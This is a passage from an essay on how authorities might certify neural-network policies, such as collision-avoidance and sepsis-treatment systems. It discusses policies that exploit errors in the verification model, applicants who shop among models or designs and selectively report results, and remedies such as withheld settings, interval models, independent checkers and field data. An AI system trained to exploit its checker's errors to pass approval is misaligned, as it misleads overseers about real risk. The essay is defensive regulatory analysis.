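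The dispute has continued. Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key* reports that when the Fed proposed to disclose its models and scenarios, Governor Michael Barr dissented and warned of "illusory comfort" in the banking system's resilience.

Guynn's comparison works less well for a neural policy. A speed limit applies to the speed that police measure, but a limit on a computed collision probability applies to a model's estimate of the real risk. A bank also has to look for the model's weak points, whereas training a policy on the authority's model finds them automatically. It would make sense for the authority to publish the model's structure, sources and assumptions but withhold some of what the final check uses.

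### Making the final check more independent

The most direct remedy is to check the design on a second model that the designer hasn't used. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, it will on average give the chosen design's true failure probability of 0.05. But two sepsis models built from the same hospital's records would share many errors, as would two collision models that use ICAO's standard pilot. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model will give about 0.038, which is hardly closer to the true value than the first model's 0.035.

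The second model also becomes less useful each time an applicant learns a result from it. If an applicant could submit ten of the equally good designs, one after another, the chance of a wrong pass at a threshold of 0.04 would again be 82%. To bring that back to 16%, the authority would have to lower the threshold to about 0.029 or allow fewer attempts.

The authority could also publish the model but withhold its exact settings. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes how the Fed used to publish its scenarios only after the banks' positions were fixed. For VerticalCAS, an authority could announce that pilots accelerate the wrong way between 10% and 30% of the time, then choose the exact values after the applicant had deposited the network's fingerprint. If the policy met the requirement at 59 settings drawn at random from that range, the authority could be 95% confident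 that it fails at no more than 5% of the settings in the range. All 59 tests would still share the model's structure, including the doubtful assumption that a pilot's behaviour in one second is independent of the next.

If the authority can check the whole range, it doesn't need to keep the settings secret. An interval model evaluates a policy at the least favourable values, so the policy can't benefit from an error within the range. In the example with ten treatments, 19 survivors out of 20 would count as a survival chance of only about 0.66, once the intervals are wide enough to hold for all ten treatments at once. The guaranteed overall survival would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.66 = 0.76. This bound is valid but below the 0.85 threshold, so the applicant would have to collect more data even though the policy actually meets the threshold.

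Delgrange discusses a similar rule for training, called safe policy improvement. The learner keeps all the models consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is certifiably better under every model. So far, these methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general settings.

Of these remedies, only field data can reveal something missing from every model. The designer will want the same data to improve the next version, so the authority should set some aside before anyone fits a model to them. Records of the old policy may also contain few of the situations that the new one tends to produce. If the new policy gives larger doses, for example, the authority needs data on patients who received them.

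How much a regulator should rely on data collected after approval depends partly on how hard the approval is to reverse. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) analyse activities that are costly to undo and whose harm becomes clear only once they begin, and work out when a regulator should commit not to re-evaluate. A collision-avoidance network that airlines could quickly replace with the older system would be a better candidate for early, limited approval than one that the whole aircraft depends on. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) compare approval beforehand with withdrawal and liability afterwards, and conclude that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. This seems a poor fit for rare catastrophic failures, because an authority might wait years for evidence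 that would prompt it to withdraw approval.

### Separate people, same model

Aviation software standards already separate designers from checkers, but the separation is between people. Under DO-178C, verification is independent if someone other than an item's developer verifies it, or a tool does the equivalent. The standard requires independence for 30 of 71 objectives at level A, 18 of 69 at level B, 5 of 62 at level C and 2 of 26 at level D.

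A colleague who never worked on a network could verify it independently using the environment model it was trained on. This check catches mistakes in the calculation, such as a wrong setting or a misread result, but not mistakes in the environment model, because the colleague and the designer use the same one. An authority would also need to require that people who didn't train the network build or validate the approval model, preferably from different data.

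Aviation authorities also audit software projects in stages, usually planning, development, verification and a final review. For a neural policy, the planning audit would be the time to agree on the environment model, the requirement and the threshold. Otherwise, an applicant could finish the network and then pick whichever defensible environment model gave it the best score. Picking the most favorable of ten equally plausible models would produce the same bias as picking the best-looking of ten designs.

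At the verification audit, the authority could ask for a log of every design that the applicant had checked on the model. A design chosen as the best of 100 deserves more suspicion than one that was the only design checked. However, the log would understate how much the network had been fitted to the model, because reinforcement learning adjusts the network thousands of times between formal checks.

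Delgrange proposes building the verifier into the learning system, where it is "no longer an external auditor" and steers each update. This could well produce better policies. But a policy trained this way has already satisfied the built-in verifier, so checking it again on the same model would add almost nothing to the case for approval.

### When a retrained network needs a new approval

European aviation rules classify design changes as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that matter for airworthiness. A suitably approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, but major ones usually go to EASA. For software, engineers use change impact analysis to identify which earlier evidence no longer holds. With conventional code, they can trace a changed line to the requirements and tests it affects. Retraining a neural network may change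 every weight, so all the earlier evidence about its behaviour could be invalid.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which draws on standards and expert interviews, proposes that certification include overseeing retraining and detecting changing conditions. It finds that practical guidance for systems in service is still vague or leaves the matter to developers and operators.

US medical device law is more developed on this point. Since December 2022, it has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

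For a sepsis policy, a plan might allow retraining on newer records from the same kind of patient, provided the policy keeps the same 25 treatments and a survival probability of at least 0.85. The plan would not cover adding a new drug or treating children. It should also specify which model the manufacturer will use for the final check. If the manufacturer trains and tests every update on one model, each update is another chance for the policy to exploit that model's errors.

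An authority could judge whether an update is small using the earlier bound for converted networks, the probability of reaching a state where the two versions choose differently. But small changes can add up. If the approved network fails with probability 0.005 and each update has a bound of 0.002, ten updates could raise the failure probability to 0.025. The authority should therefore compare each update with the version it approved, not with the previous update. The bound also holds only within the model. If traffic has become denser or hospitals have changed their treatment of sepsis, the authority needs to reconsider the model, even if the network hasn't changed.

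### How thresholds change what applicants do

An approval threshold also affects which products applicants submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, testing an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, testing one gains $40 million on average. If companies test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

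Checking a neural policy on a model may cost much less than a trial, which would strengthen the incentive to submit bad policies. If a submission cost $10,000 and approval were worth $10 million, submitting a bad policy would be profitable on average as long as its chance of passing were above 0.1%. That chance includes cases where the policy passes because of errors in the model.

Bates and colleagues propose limiting the applicant's reward according to the strength of its evidence. They measure evidence with an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is bad. If the reward never exceeds the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, applicants can't profit on average from bad products.

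Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to applicants who can stop testing whenever the results look good. Their method lets the regulator widen approval in stages. The regulator updates the score as data arrive, and the chance that a bad product's score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could grant a limited licence worth $50 million when the score reaches 10, and a wider one worth a further $500 million when it reaches 100. A bad product would then earn at most 50/10 + 500/100 = $10 million on average, no more than the entry cost. The guarantee requires data from the real product, because runs on a flawed model could also raise a bad policy's score.

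Applicants also decide how much evidence to collect. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models this decision. In the model, anyone who submits a product worse than the existing one runs the smallest trial allowed, because more data would tend to show that it is worse. A looser significance threshold attracts weaker products, while a stricter one can deter good products that would earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases. When Hossain and colleagues applied the model to three major categories of drugs, the usual 5% threshold fitted the median revenues in those markets well.

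*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a developer who pays for research bit by bit and can give up at any time. A stricter approval standard makes the developer give up sooner, because approval would take more research. A regulator that commits to a standard in advance therefore chooses a more lenient one than a regulator that can keep asking for more evidence, and both the regulator and the developer are better off. If research is free and delay does no harm, commitment leads to the right decision every time.

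Model checking is research about the model, and finding out whether the model is right is still expensive. When approval depends on a threshold for a single computed probability, applicants have little reason to pay for that work. Interval models give them a reason, because more data narrow the intervals and make it easier for a good policy to pass.

Henry and Ottaviani assume that developers report their results truthfully. An earlier version of their paper, *Research and the Approval Process* (2014), also considers developers who withhold results. Data from real trials give some reason to question truthful reporting. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2020), Adda, Decker and Ottaviani found a jump in the number of results just past the 5% significance threshold in late-stage trials by small companies. Late-stage trials also had more significant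 results than earlier ones. Continuing only with promising drugs explained almost all of this excess for large companies, but only part of it for small ones.

Dropping weak candidates is sensible, and designers of neural policies should do it too. The authority needs to know that it happened, because the best candidate's score is weaker evidence if many others were dropped. Applicants could also choose favourable test conditions. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which participants acting as researchers used private information to select samples that would win approval, much as theory predicted, while those acting as evaluators departed significantly from the predictions. For a collision-avoidance network, the corresponding choice is the mix of encounters in the test, which the authority should fix before it receives the network.
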